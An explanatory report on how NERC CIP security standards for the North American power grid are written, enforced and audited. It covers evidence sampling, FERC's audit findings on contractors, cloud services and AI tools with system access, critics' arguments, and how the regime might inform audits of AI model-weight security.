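# NERC CIP audits of electric utilities: compliance, real security, and lessons for protecting AI model weights

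## The grid's mandatory security standards and who enforces them

The NERC CIP (Critical Infrastructure Protection) standards are the mandatory security rules for North America's high-voltage power system. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a not-for-profit that writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid. Power companies under the CIP standards must protect certain computers, and the buildings that house them, in specified ways. They must also keep evidence of this protection and show it to auditors, and violations can lead to fines.

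### How a voluntary body became an enforcer

NERC began as a voluntary organisation after a 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, and for four decades it could not force utilities to follow its standards. A blackout on August 14, 2003 discredited that arrangement. It cut power across parts of eight US states and Ontario, in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

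The two governments formed the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the failure to ordinary neglect at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. FirstEnergy had not kept trees clear of its transmission lines, and three major lines failed as a result. Its control-room monitoring had broken down, so its operators did not understand what was happening. The report listed four groups of causes, none of which involved an attack.

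The Task Force counted seven violations of NERC's standards, none of which NERC could punish. It wrote that NERC had "no structural independence from the industry it represents" and no authority to enforce compliance. NERC did audit companies, but some regions did so much more thoroughly than others, and a company that did badly did not have to fix anything. The Task Force also found the standards "frequently administrative and technical rather than results-oriented", and critics still make a similar complaint about the CIP standards. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

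Congress provided for mandatory grid standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the basic US law on electricity regulation. Under section 215, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate transmission, certifies a single "Electric Reliability Organization" outside government to write the standards. Once FERC approves them, they bind every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system. The organisation must be independent of the companies it polices, but must give them fair representation in the choice of its directors. It covers its costs through charges spread among electricity users.

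Only NERC applied for the role (Task Force, *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations*, 2006), and FERC certified it on July 20, 2006 (NERC, *Assuring the Reliability of the Bulk Power System*, 2024). General reliability standards, on matters such as operating limits and operator training, came before the security standards. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 general standards that NERC had submitted (Electricity Forum, *FERC proposes reliability standards, adopts penalty policy*). By July 2008 NERC had filed its first group of penalties, which FERC's *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008) called a milestone in the move from voluntary to enforceable rules.

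### From FERC down to the utility

FERC is the highest authority in this system. It approves standards and reviews penalties, and it can investigate and fine a company without waiting for NERC. Its staff have led their own CIP audits every year since fiscal year 2016. FERC may also audit the regional auditors to check that they do robust work and remain independent.

NERC operates in the United States, Canada and part of Mexico, and Robb (2026), testifying to Congress on its behalf, called it an international regulatory authority. Its legal force varies by place. Canadian provinces adopt the standards under their own laws, and section 215 does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii, whose grids are not connected to those of the other states.

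NERC delegates most of the monitoring and enforcement to six Regional Entities: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, the Texas Reliability Entity and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. These are also private bodies, and the statute requires their boards to be independent, balanced among stakeholders, or a mix of the two. The Texas Reliability Entity alone counts 358 companies in its territory, which covers about three quarters of the state's land and 90% of its electricity demand.

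Registered entities, the companies that must register with NERC and comply with its standards, are at the bottom of the hierarchy. NERC put their number at about 1,400 in 2024. Registration has since expanded to smaller plants that feed the grid through power electronics, such as solar farms and batteries. According to WECC, the western Regional Entity, the expansion covers plants that have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) and connect at 60 kilovolts or more, and these plants must comply from May 15, 2026.

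NERC, or a Regional Entity acting for it, must notify the company and offer it a hearing before finding a violation. NERC then files any penalty with FERC, and the penalty can take effect no sooner than the 31st day after the filing. FERC may affirm, change or set aside the penalty. The amount must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take into account how promptly the company tried to fix the problem.

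Congress first capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the cap. In 2025, FERC raised it from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648 (*Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments*, 2025). That cap still applies because Russell Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts after a government shutdown left statisticians without the price data for the calculation. The legal maximum for one violation that lasts thirty days is therefore about $47.5 million, though actual fines can be lower.

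### Why local distribution falls outside

In the statute, "bulk-power system" means the facilities and control systems needed to run an interconnected transmission network, plus the generation needed to keep that network reliable. NERC works with a narrower term, "bulk electric system", which covers a subset of the bulk-power system. Its FERC-approved definition broadly includes equipment that operates or connects at 100 kilovolts or higher, subject to a list of inclusions and exclusions.

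Local distribution, the lower-voltage network that carries power from a substation to homes and shops, is in neither. Section 215 excludes it by name. Section 201, an older part of the Federal Power Act, already excluded local distribution, which the states regulate, from FERC's general jurisdiction. Congress kept that division in 2005 and left each state free to act on the safety and reliability of its own electric service, as long as the state's actions do not contradict a federal standard.

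The exclusion also fits what the law is meant to prevent. Section 215 defines reliable operation as running the system so that a sudden disturbance, including a cybersecurity incident, does not cause "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures". The August 2003 blackout was a failure of this kind. The definition does not require that every city keep its power, and an intruder who cut off a city through its distribution network alone might never touch a computer that the CIP standards protect.

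The definition of a cybersecurity incident also focuses on disruption. It covers malicious acts and suspicious events that disrupt, or were attempts to disrupt, the devices and networks essential to the system. Copying files while leaving everything running does not fit this definition easily.

### The standards, from eight to fourteen

NERC had an interim cybersecurity standard in place in August 2003, the month of the blackout. It called for a security strategy, periodic risk assessments, access controls, employee background screening and clear lines of responsibility. NERC's board accepted eight permanent standards, CIP-002 to CIP-009, on May 2, 2006. They became legally binding in the United States only in January 2008, when FERC approved them in Order No. 706 and told NERC to start changing them.

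The largest revision was version 5, which FERC approved in Order No. 791 in 2013. Earlier versions required companies to identify their critical assets and protect the computers essential to them. Version 5 divided the covered computers into high, medium and low impact and set requirements for each level. The ratings apply to "BES Cyber Systems" (BES stands for bulk electric system), which are groups of devices whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes.

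There are now fourteen standards, CIP-002 to CIP-015.

| Standards | What they demand of a company |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify the computer systems that matter to the grid and rate each by the harm its loss could do |
| CIP-003, CIP-004 | Make a senior manager responsible, adopt security policies, train staff and screen people before they get access |
| CIP-005, CIP-006 | Put the systems behind a network boundary with controlled entry points, and behind locked and monitored doors |
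| CIP-007, CIP-010 | Manage patches, block malware, keep logs, track every change of configuration and look for vulnerabilities |
| CIP-008, CIP-009 | Have plans to respond to an incident, report it and restore what it damaged |
| CIP-011, CIP-012 | Protect sensitive information about the systems, and the data that control centres send each other |
| CIP-013 | Manage the security risks that come with suppliers' hardware and software |
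| CIP-014 | Protect the most important transmission substations against physical attack |
| CIP-015 | Watch the traffic inside protected networks for signs of an intruder who has already entered |

Each standard changes on its own schedule, and the number after the second hyphen gives the version. In fiscal year 2025, FERC's auditors checked companies against CIP-003-8. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that FERC has since approved CIP-003-11, which adds password safeguards for remote users and intrusion detection at low-impact systems. In the same batch, FERC approved updates to eleven standards to let companies use virtualization, in which one physical machine does the work of several.

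### Who writes the text

A standard starts with a drafting team of industry volunteers. The team posts a draft for public comment, revises it, and puts it to an industry vote. If it passes, the draft goes to NERC's board of trustees, and NERC then files it with FERC. FERC can send the standard back, or approve it if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. In deciding, FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

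FERC can also start the process itself. Section 215 lets it order NERC to submit a new or modified standard that "addresses a specific matter". FERC cannot write the standard, so its order identifies the problem, and the standard then goes through drafting and balloting.

People who run power plants know which security measures will trip a generator, so a rule they helped write is more likely to work on their equipment. The drawback is that companies vote on their own obligations. The Task Force remarked in 2004 that weak standards reflected at least as much on the industry that drafted and voted on them as on NERC. The 2005 Act gave FERC the power to reject a weak standard and demand a stronger one, but the industry still drafted and voted on standards first. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues), an interview study of 22 people who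 had implemented, audited or drafted the standards, observes that a consensus model may produce incremental change where a new threat calls for rapid change.

### Computers that run machines

The CIP standards mostly protect operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment rather than handle office work such as email and payroll. In a power company, these include turbine controllers, the relays that open a circuit breaker when a line faults, and the screens operators use to monitor the grid. As Sahin and colleagues note, such systems control industrial processes in real time, so a compromise can do physical damage, and their security depends on restricting physical access as well as protecting passwords.

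Patching is the clearest example of the difference. An office can install a software fix overnight and restart its laptops, and if something breaks, a few people lose a morning's work. A controller in a running power plant may have no convenient time to restart, and the patch could change how it behaves. The plant will usually want the equipment vendor to test the patch first, and may then wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Some controllers are so old that no vendor still supplies patches for them. CIP-007 allows a company that cannot safely install a patch to write a plan to reduce the risk by other means.

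The 2003 blackout showed some of what can go wrong when such computers fail. FirstEnergy's computer failures began at 2:14 p.m., almost two hours before the blackout, and the utility had no procedure for properly testing its monitoring tools after a repair. An engineer may have good reason to hesitate before changing a working control system, but the delay may leave a known security hole open for months.

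### Compliance and security

The regulator's own staff distinguish compliance from security. After the fiscal year 2025 audits, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reported that most of the companies' protective processes and procedures met the mandatory requirements, but that "potential noncompliance and security risks remained". The staff also recommended voluntary practices outside the standards that would improve security.

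The standards set a minimum that an auditor can check. A foreign state's hackers have time and money, and no reason to limit their attacks to what the auditor checked. Anyone who wants to apply this regime elsewhere, for instance to audit how AI developers protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and all a thief needs to copy it), should first find out whether a utility that passes its CIP audits could withstand such hackers.

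## How an audit gathers and judges evidence

In a CIP audit, a Regional Entity checks a power company's records, staff and equipment against the text of the standards. The company learns of the audit months in advance and supplies most of the evidence itself, and the auditors decide which parts to examine closely.

### Notice and scope

NERC's Rules of Procedure have long required an audit at least every three years for companies that direct the grid in real time: reliability coordinators, which oversee wide areas; balancing authorities, which keep supply matched to demand; and transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines. The rules set no fixed interval for other companies, such as most power plant owners, but auditing them about every six years became customary.

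Under NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)*, each Regional Entity now adjusts how often and how closely it monitors a company according to the risk that the company poses to the grid. It can conduct a full audit, spot-check a few requirements, or have the company certify its own compliance. A full audit is the most thorough of these methods.

Auditors also use risk to decide which requirements to examine. NERC and the Regional Entities set out their priorities in an annual Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Implementation Plan (CMEP IP), most recently Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP*. *Prioritizing risks in the latest Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program* (Stradford and Fitzgerald, 2025) lists remote connectivity and supply chains among the priorities for 2026. According to Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update*, its staff weigh the shared priorities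 against each company's "inherent and performance risks", roughly the harm its equipment could do and how well it has complied so far.

Auditors also consider a company's own safeguards against mistakes, such as an automatic warning a week before a deadline. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) announced a new NERC guide to how auditors assess these "internal controls".

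Scoping an audit by risk keeps auditors from spending days on minor matters. It also means a company can pass without anyone having checked every requirement that applies to it.

### The evidence request

The formal notice comes about 90 days before the audit. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Tips and Reminders* (2023), the notice includes a spreadsheet called the CIP Evidence Request Tool, which all the Regional Entities use to keep their requests consistent. In ReliabilityFirst's territory, the company had ten business days to fill in the inventory tabs and return them.

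In what NERC calls Level 1, the company supplies its policies and procedures along with complete lists of whatever the rules cover. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes separate tabs for these lists, including devices, network perimeters, the access points through those perimeters, removable media, personnel and procurement. The auditors then choose a sample size and select items from the lists. In Level 2, they request detailed proof of what the company did for each selected item. NPCC's *CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned* (2023), a set of slides from the northeastern Regional Entity, tells companies to write a narrative answer to each request and cite the files that support it.

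NERC also publishes an audit worksheet for each standard. The worksheet contains the text of every requirement, space for the company to explain how it complies, and the checks the auditor should make. A utility can therefore read most of the questions years before the audit. This is fair to companies and should make audits more uniform, but it lets a compliance department organise its work around the worksheet.

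A company can use the 90 days' notice to tidy its files and close open problems, but it cannot honestly create a record for a check it missed two years earlier. The inventory is a greater weakness than the early notice, because the company writes it and the auditors draw their samples from it. They cannot select a device that is missing from the inventory, although they may find it in a network diagram or on a site visit.

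### Interviews, site visit and findings

Once the auditors have read the files, they interview the people who do the work. An engineer may have to show how she approves a colleague's access, or open the firewall's settings so that the auditors can compare them with the submitted copy. The auditors may also visit control centres and substations to check doors, badge readers and equipment cabinets. They can do some of this by video, but they cannot physically test the doors themselves that way.

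The audit team presents its preliminary findings in an exit briefing. The company can comment on a draft report before the Regional Entity sends the final version to NERC. Auditors refer any "potential noncompliance" to enforcement staff, who decide whether it was a violation and what should follow. Auditors can also recommend improvements or record an "area of concern", which is a practice that breaks no requirement yet but could lead to a violation. People disagree about whether two teams would reach the same findings from the same files.

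### One requirement in detail

Requirement R2 of CIP-007, on security patches, shows what auditors do with a single rule. It applies to high-impact and medium-impact systems and certain associated equipment. The company must have a process for tracking, evaluating and installing patches, and must identify the sources it will monitor for them, usually software vendors. At least once every 35 calendar days, it must check whether newly released patches apply to its devices.

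If a patch applies, the company has another 35 days from the evaluation to install it, write a dated plan to reduce the risk by other means, or revise an existing plan. The plan must include a timeframe, which the company chooses. The company must carry out the plan within that timeframe unless its responsible senior manager or a delegate approves a revision or an extension.

In Level 1, a utility would submit its written process and its list of devices. Suppose the auditors then select a server in a control centre. In Level 2, the utility would look up the software on that server and submit dated patch evaluations for all of it. It might add an export from its patching tool with installation dates, or the mitigation plans for patches it did not install. The auditors would compare the dates and check that the utility had not left out any software.

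A three-year audit period requires at least 31 evaluations for every patch source. A utility with 40 sources would need at least 1,240 dated evaluations, plus evidence of what it did about each applicable patch. It would violate the requirement if it let 36 days pass between two evaluations or left out one vendor.

The deadlines do not correspond very closely to the danger. Suppose a vendor releases an important patch the day after a utility's monthly evaluation. The utility can wait almost 35 days to evaluate the patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan, so it can leave the vulnerability unpatched for about ten weeks and still comply. Another utility that evaluated the same patch on day 36 and installed it that afternoon would be in violation, even though it would be safer than the first.

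The utility's written process proves that a procedure exists, and its dated evaluations and installation records are evidence that people followed it. These documents don't show whether the patched server would stop an attacker, who might use a stolen password or a flaw the vendor has not discovered. Auditors can at least confirm that the patch is installed by reading the software version from the server itself.

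### What a clean sample shows

Auditors cannot examine every record for every device at a large utility, so they rely on samples. Suppose a utility has 500 devices, of which 10 are out of compliance, and an auditor draws 30 at random. The chance that the first device is compliant is 490 in 500. If it is, the chance for the next one is 489 in 499, and so on through all 30 draws. The chance of seeing none of the 10 is therefore

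(490/500) × (489/499) × … × (461/471) ≈ 0.54.

The auditor is slightly more likely than not to find nothing wrong. If the same 10 devices were still out of compliance at the next audit, and the auditor again sampled 30 devices at random, the chance of both audits missing all 10 would be about 29%.

The auditor would have to examine 129 of the 500 devices, more than a quarter of the inventory, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 noncompliant devices. If only one device were noncompliant, a sample of 30 would miss it 94% of the time.

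A clean sample of 30 is evidence against widespread noncompliance. If 100 of the 500 devices were out of compliance, the auditor would almost certainly find some of them. If 46 were, about 9% of the inventory, the sample would still miss them all about one time in twenty. An auditor who finds no faults in 30 devices can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below roughly 9%, but has little reason to think it is zero.

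Real audits differ from this example in ways that can help the auditor. An auditor who knows the equipment may do better than chance by picking the oldest controllers, or devices at a plant the company has just bought. Faults also tend to share a cause. If a company left one vendor off its list of patch sources, every device with that vendor's software will have the same gap, and one such device in the sample is enough to reveal it. The auditor is more likely to miss an isolated mistake, such as a default password on a single machine, even though that could be enough to let an intruder in.

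### The audits that FERC leads

FERC staff lead yearly CIP audits in which staff from NERC and the Regional Entities also take part. According to FERC's 2025 report, audit staff send data requests and hold webinars and calls to discuss the scope and any compliance concerns. During virtual and on-site visits, they interview the company's technical experts, watch them demonstrate their procedures, and question the managers and employees responsible for the tasks in scope. They also inspect equipment in operation in the field. For some requirements, they use samples.

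Demonstrations are a useful check on the paperwork. When an employee has to remove a former colleague's access in front of an auditor, for example, they may find that the written steps no longer match the software. Field inspections depend more on the company, because auditors inspect devices that the company itself has identified as high, medium or low impact.

The main finding hardly changes from year to year. In 2021, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*, FERC staff found that most of the audited companies' processes met the mandatory requirements, but also found "potential compliance infractions". FERC (2024) again reported that most protections met the requirements but that potential noncompliance and security risks remained. Staff repeated this finding in 2025 and in the report published on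 October 13, 2026, which Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises.

Progress is hard to judge from this finding. The audits are non-public, and the 2025 report says only that staff audited "several" companies, without naming them or counting the requirements each one failed, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The companies may also differ from year to year, in which case even a real improvement at last year's companies would not appear in this year's finding. The separate lessons are more informative than this finding because they describe what went wrong.

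### Scans instead of break-ins

Neither FERC's audits, as FERC describes them, nor ordinary regional audits include an attempted intrusion. The auditors do not send staff a fake email to steal a password, or try to get from the office network into a control centre. The CIP standards do not require a company to hire anyone else to try, although it can choose to.

Instead, CIP-010 requires the company to carry out vulnerability assessments or hire a contractor to do them. High-impact and medium-impact systems must be assessed at least once every 15 calendar months, and the assessment can be "paper or active". In a paper assessment, staff review documents such as network diagrams, firewall rules and lists of open ports. In an active one, they use tools to probe the network and see which devices and services respond.

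High-impact systems also need an active assessment at least every 36 months, where technically feasible. The company can run it on a test system that models the live one, or on the live system in a way that minimises harm. It must generally also run an active assessment on a new high-impact device before putting it into service. A company with only medium-impact systems can do a paper assessment every time.

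The company must then document what it found and write an action plan with dates for fixing or reducing the weaknesses. An auditor checks that the company did the assessment on time and has a plan, so an assessment that finds 200 weaknesses can still meet the requirement. This is sensible, because a company that expected punishment for its findings would have a reason to search less carefully.

Break-in tests call for caution because a probe, like an untested patch, could disrupt a controller in a running plant. But a scan provides much less information than a break-in test about an attacker's chances. It lists each device's weaknesses, while an intruder may combine several minor ones, such as a reused password and a forgotten remote connection, to reach something important. The 2021 recommendations that Akin Gump describes included credential-based scans, in which the scanning tool logs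 in to a device and can detect missing patches and unsafe settings that are invisible from outside. Companies can ignore such recommendations where they go beyond what the standards require.

### When a contractor does the work

According to FERC's 2025 report, a company may contract out compliance tasks, but it remains solely responsible for any violation and must be able to show evidence that the contractor did the work. Most of the audited companies supervised their contractors properly, but one had contracted out most of its compliance programme and did not check whether the contractor was carrying it out.

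Another company had hired a contractor to make sure that its firewall rules were current and necessary. The contractor did not finish the work, so the firewall still allowed unneeded inbound and outbound connections. An auditor who looked only at the contract would have missed this weakness. The case is some of the best evidence in the report that a CIP audit can find security problems as well as missing paperwork.

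In a third case, a company used a cloud-based system to control its doors and relied on the vendor to run the test that CIP-006 requires every 24 months. The vendor missed the deadline, and the company had no way to notice promptly. This case is harder to weigh because FERC does not report that any lock or badge reader had failed, so the only known harm is the late test.

FERC staff also described a company that left its vulnerability scans entirely to a contractor, including analyzing the results and deciding what to fix first. FERC thought the company should have taken part in those decisions. A contractor may not know which servers the operators can do without when electricity demand is high. FERC suggested firmer contracts, using alerts to monitor the contractor's actions, and keeping contractors' staff, equipment and data within the continental United States.

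### Cloud services

A company that uses a cloud service may be unable to prove that it complies, even if the service is secure. The first CIP standards predate cloud services and were written when companies owned their computers and kept them on their own premises, where an auditor could inspect them. FERC's 2025 report acknowledges that the current standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services.

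CIP-004 requires background checks on people with certain kinds of access, but a utility that uses a cloud provider does not employ the provider's engineers and may have no way to confirm that anyone checked them. CIP-010 requires the utility to record each system's configuration, including its operating system and patches, but providers often hide these details for commercial reasons. FERC thinks a provider is unlikely to let a customer run an active vulnerability assessment inside its cloud.

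In fiscal 2025, FERC's auditors found two companies that used cloud services without written agreements with their providers on roles, responsibilities and security controls. One company used a cloud service to run its door-access system. The other used one for multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way before reaching protected devices. Neither company could demonstrate compliance with CIP-004 and CIP-010.

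The missing agreements were a security weakness because each company depended on a provider whose duties nobody had written down. But multifactor authentication is one of the better defences against stolen passwords, so a utility that dropped it to avoid an audit finding could become less secure. FERC itself lists better security among the possible benefits of cloud services.

Some companies ran into compliance problems without acting recklessly. A company with low-impact systems has fewer obligations and can use the cloud, but if it acquires more equipment, its systems may move up to medium impact, and it can then no longer prove compliance. Others believed vendors who advertised their services as CIP compliant. Those services restricted access to protected areas, as CIP-006 requires, but the vendors could not demonstrate compliance with other standards that applied. NERC has begun a project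 to revise the standards for cloud services, but until FERC approves the revisions, a utility that uses cloud services for these functions will struggle to satisfy an auditor.

### AI tools with access to protected systems

One of the three lessons in FERC's October 2026 report concerns AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which FERC calls "super intelligence" tools. According to Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, auditors found such tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. Companies generally had them under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The other two lessons concern which generating equipment the rules cover.

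FERC linked the AI lesson to three requirements of CIP-004, R4 to R6. These require a company to authorise access to its protected systems and to sensitive information about them, review that access, and revoke it when someone no longer needs it. The requirements are harder to apply to an AI tool than to employees, who have names, job descriptions and leaving dates. If the tool can search every file that its user can open, a single approval may expose network diagrams and device settings that the approver didn't consider.

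Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* argues that the larger problem comes after a utility approves a tool. A vendor may add features to installed software, or change the model behind the same product name, without the utility requesting it. This might not change any item in the configuration record that CIP-010 requires. The article recommends that companies reopen an approval when a tool gains new permissions, new data connections or the ability to act without a person's consent. It also recommends keeping evidence such as the model version and the permissions before and after the change.

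This argument is the consultancy's own, and FERC's report creates no new requirement. But the argument does identify a limit of the evidence auditors now collect. Suppose a utility approves an AI tool in January to answer questions about maintenance manuals, and an update in March lets the tool submit changes to equipment settings. An auditor who selects the January approval in the autumn will find a valid record signed by the right person, but that record predates the tool's ability to submit changes.

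## Four views of what the audits achieve

NERC and the utility associations credit the CIP standards with giving the whole industry a minimum level of security. Many utility staff and consultants complain that audits take specialists away from defending the system. Outside critics think the rules cover too little equipment, the penalties are too light and too much information is kept secret. Others would keep the rules mandatory but judge companies by their security results instead of by whether they follow prescribed steps. Many people hold more than one of these views.

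### A floor under every company

*Testimony of Adrienne Lotto* (Lotto, 2026) calls the CIP standards "a floor, not a ceiling" and describes the audits as rigorous. Lotto spoke to Congress for the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025) calls the standards a "common, universal foundation". Ball runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), NERC's threat-sharing arm. *Testimony of Sharla B. Artz* (Artz, 2025) credits mandatory and voluntary standards together with a "baseline level of security". Artz spoke for the utility Xcel Energy and for the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities. All three said that standards alone cannot protect the grid.

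These witnesses work for the regulator or for the companies it regulates, so they have reasons to speak well of the arrangement. But all 22 practitioners whom Sahin and colleagues interviewed anonymously, including those who criticised the audits at length, agreed that the standards provide baseline security. One said the standards give a company "a place to start from".

The case for making the floor mandatory rests partly on what happened before it was mandatory. According to FERC, the interim standard of 2003 was voluntary, and companies certified their own compliance. In 2007 the public learned of Aurora, an experiment in which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator through a cyberattack. The government developed protective measures. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009) records a hearing in October 2007, when no CIP standard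 was yet binding. Subcommittee chairman James Langevin said there that he had reason to believe that the electric sector had not fully adopted the measures. He gave no figures in his opening statement, but he asked FERC to investigate.

The argument is stronger because the grid is interconnected. The 2003 blackout showed that one utility's neglect can cut off power to its neighbours, so a company that saves money on security also puts others at risk. Detailed rules may also suit companies that cannot design their own defences. One utility employee told Sahin and colleagues that small utilities "want NERC to tell them exactly what to do", while large ones would rather work it out themselves.

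### Specialists who produce evidence

Some utilities take people off operations and maintenance to gather evidence for an audit. A consultant who has also worked on compliance inside utilities told Sahin and colleagues that this is "a distraction to security and reliability". Another interviewee, who has helped draft the standards, said the time spent preparing for audits "exceeds the value to security". A third, who has been an auditor, said checking for new patches every 35 days was probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Many vendors don't say which of their patches fix security problems, so staff have to sort them all and document that they did.

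Companies also rehearse for audits. The consultant described holding mock audits in which she plays a hostile auditor, then an overly friendly one who gets employees "talking about stuff they should not be talking about". An engineer who has been through this will probably give the real auditor short answers. That protects the company, but the auditor may hear less about the weaknesses that worry the engineer most.

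The blog Smart Grid Security found the same habit in a compliance manual's instruction that utilities have a documented process and at least one other record for each requirement. The blogger asked whether there were better ways to run and secure a utility, but still thought the standards were necessary until most utilities did these things on their own. He also quoted Stephen Flanagan, a FERC auditor, telling an audience that "Security, not violations, is the primary focus."

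Tom Alrich, a CIP compliance consultant and blogger, blames the wording of many requirements. An early version of the malware rule made utilities request a formal exception for every switch, router or controller that could not run antivirus software. Its replacement, Requirement R3 of CIP-007, lets utilities choose the method, and Alrich (2017) had heard almost no complaints about it. The patching rule, R2 of the same standard, still prescribes the steps and the deadlines.

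CIP-013, which covers suppliers, mainly requires a company to write and carry out a plan for managing supplier risk. Alrich (2017), in *How will CIP-013 be audited?*, argued that a much larger share of a utility's spending on such a rule goes to security rather than pure compliance, because a well-funded utility should be making such a plan anyway.

### Too narrow, too lenient, too secret

Joe Weiss, an engineer and consultant on control systems, has argued for years that the standards leave out the equipment that matters. In Control Global's *The NERC CIPs* (2009), he complained that the standards were written "from a compliance rather than security perspective". He listed what they excluded at the time, including distribution, telecommunications, and links that use non-routable protocols, such as direct serial connections that do not carry traffic between networks. He estimated that these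 links made up 75–80% of a typical utility's control-system communications.

Weiss's most vivid example concerns process sensors, which measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and voltage. In *The NERC CIPS are not designed to keep the electric industry safe* (Control Global, 2020), he described a utility that found thousands of its sensors connected to its corporate network, and through that to the public internet. The sensors could not authenticate commands or log intrusions, and an attacker who altered their readings could mislead both the operators and the automatic safety systems. As far as Weiss could tell, the connection broke no CIP requirement, though filing paperwork late would have. He did not name the utility, so outsiders cannot check his account.

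The regulators have since moved somewhat closer to his view. Energy Central's *FERC and NERC discussions to include process sensors* quotes a NERC representative as saying at a March 2025 workshop that a sensor falls under the standards if its data could affect a dispatcher's decision within 15 minutes. The remark did not change any rule. According to Georgoulis, in *CIP Roadmap*, NERC also found in January 2026 that grid operations depend increasingly on low-impact systems, the lowest tier of equipment.

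Michael Mabee (2021), an author and campaigner on grid security, told the Energy Department that the industry writes its own standards and fills them with exemptions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made a similar complaint about NERC's board. Rosen (2019), in *FERC Should Require Naming Utilities With Repeat Cybersecurity Violations*, reported that nine of the board's twelve members came from the utility industry, and argued that this left NERC too close to the companies it oversees. The group also thought it unsafe to rely on utilities to report their own violations, and wanted more protection for whistleblowers.

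Some insiders share the complaint about leniency. Sahin and colleagues interviewed a man who had worked as an auditor, at a utility and on a drafting team. He wanted more fines because he thought the existing ones were not enough.

Mabee campaigns mainly against secrecy. In *CIP Coverup* (2019), he counted 253 FERC penalty dockets since July 2010, covering about 1,500 unnamed entities. The only names officially disclosed were those FERC released in response to freedom-of-information requests. He also published an exchange in which a FERC commissioner asked Robb of NERC whether fear of embarrassment was part of a company's incentive to comply, and Robb answered, "Absolutely."

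Thomas Popik of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, another campaign group, told S&P Global (2020) that foreign adversaries already know the grid's weaknesses and that secrecy hides them only from the American public. Utility associations reply that attackers can learn where to look from a published violation. The staffs of FERC and NERC sided with the associations in 2020, Utility Dive reported.

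### Alrich's reply to Weiss

Weiss based one of his attacks on a doctoral thesis by Marlene Ladendorff about the standards' effect on reliability. Alrich answered the attack point by point after FERC approved version 5. He was also a critic of version 5 and joked that he held the record for complaints about it, but he thought most of Weiss's points were factually or logically wrong.

Alrich accused Weiss of blaming the standards for opposite things. The early versions did not cover any computers at a site without an outside routable connection, so some utilities replaced modern network cable with old-fashioned serial cable, which they calculated would be cheaper than complying. Weiss condemned this, then predicted that utilities would connect substation equipment to outside networks to support a compliance requirement. Alrich agreed that utilities had cut connections and thought this had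 probably done some harm, but he did not see how the same standards could also cause utilities to add them. They could, since one utility may remove a connection to avoid the rules while another adds one to collect compliance evidence.

Alrich answered that the law puts distribution outside FERC's jurisdiction, and he doubted that Congress would ever create a single regulator for the whole grid. He also pointed out that version 5 rates smaller facilities as low impact instead of leaving them out. If Weiss considered the low-impact rules too weak, Alrich wanted him to say so and propose better ones.

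The thesis also described a utility whose compliance staff cancelled an exercise because it might have revealed a violation they would have to report. Alrich had not come across such a case but found it believable. He called the tactic short-sighted, because a company fares much worse when an auditor finds a violation than when it reports one itself. He added that any mandatory rule tempts some people not to look for violations, so the story was not an argument against CIP in particular.

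Finally, Weiss said that the United States had already had four major "cyber-related" outages, and that full compliance would not have prevented any of them. Alrich had never heard of these outages, and Weiss gave no details. The two men may also have meant different things by "cyber-related". Computer faults can cause such an outage without an attacker, as software failures helped to do in 2003. Weiss's count can therefore be consistent with Ball's statement in 2025 that no loss of power in North America could be attributed to a cyberattack.

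Despite his tone, Alrich accepted the points about cut connections, lawyers who preferred not to know, and the standards' omission of distribution networks. In another case from the thesis, NERC staff wanted a company to remove the most sophisticated network protection that one interviewee had seen, and the company needed six months to talk them out of it. Alrich took this as proof that the standards were too prescriptive. By 2019 he had moved closer to Weiss's view on distribution. Alrich (2019) wrote that attackers now concentrated on it, while regulators worked on transmission and large generation because they had the power to act there.

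### Keep the mandate, change the test

Alrich wants the standards rewritten but kept mandatory. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?* sets out Alrich's general principles for new standards and new rules for enforcing them. Each standard would state a security objective and let each company choose how to meet it. A utility that checks for patches a day late but installs the important one that afternoon breaks the current rule, though it would do well under a test of whether it fixes dangerous flaws quickly.

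A few requirements already work this way. In an article that Alrich (2017) describes, Lew Folkerth of ReliabilityFirst called the rule for USB sticks and other temporary equipment "the epitome of a non-prescriptive, results-based standard".

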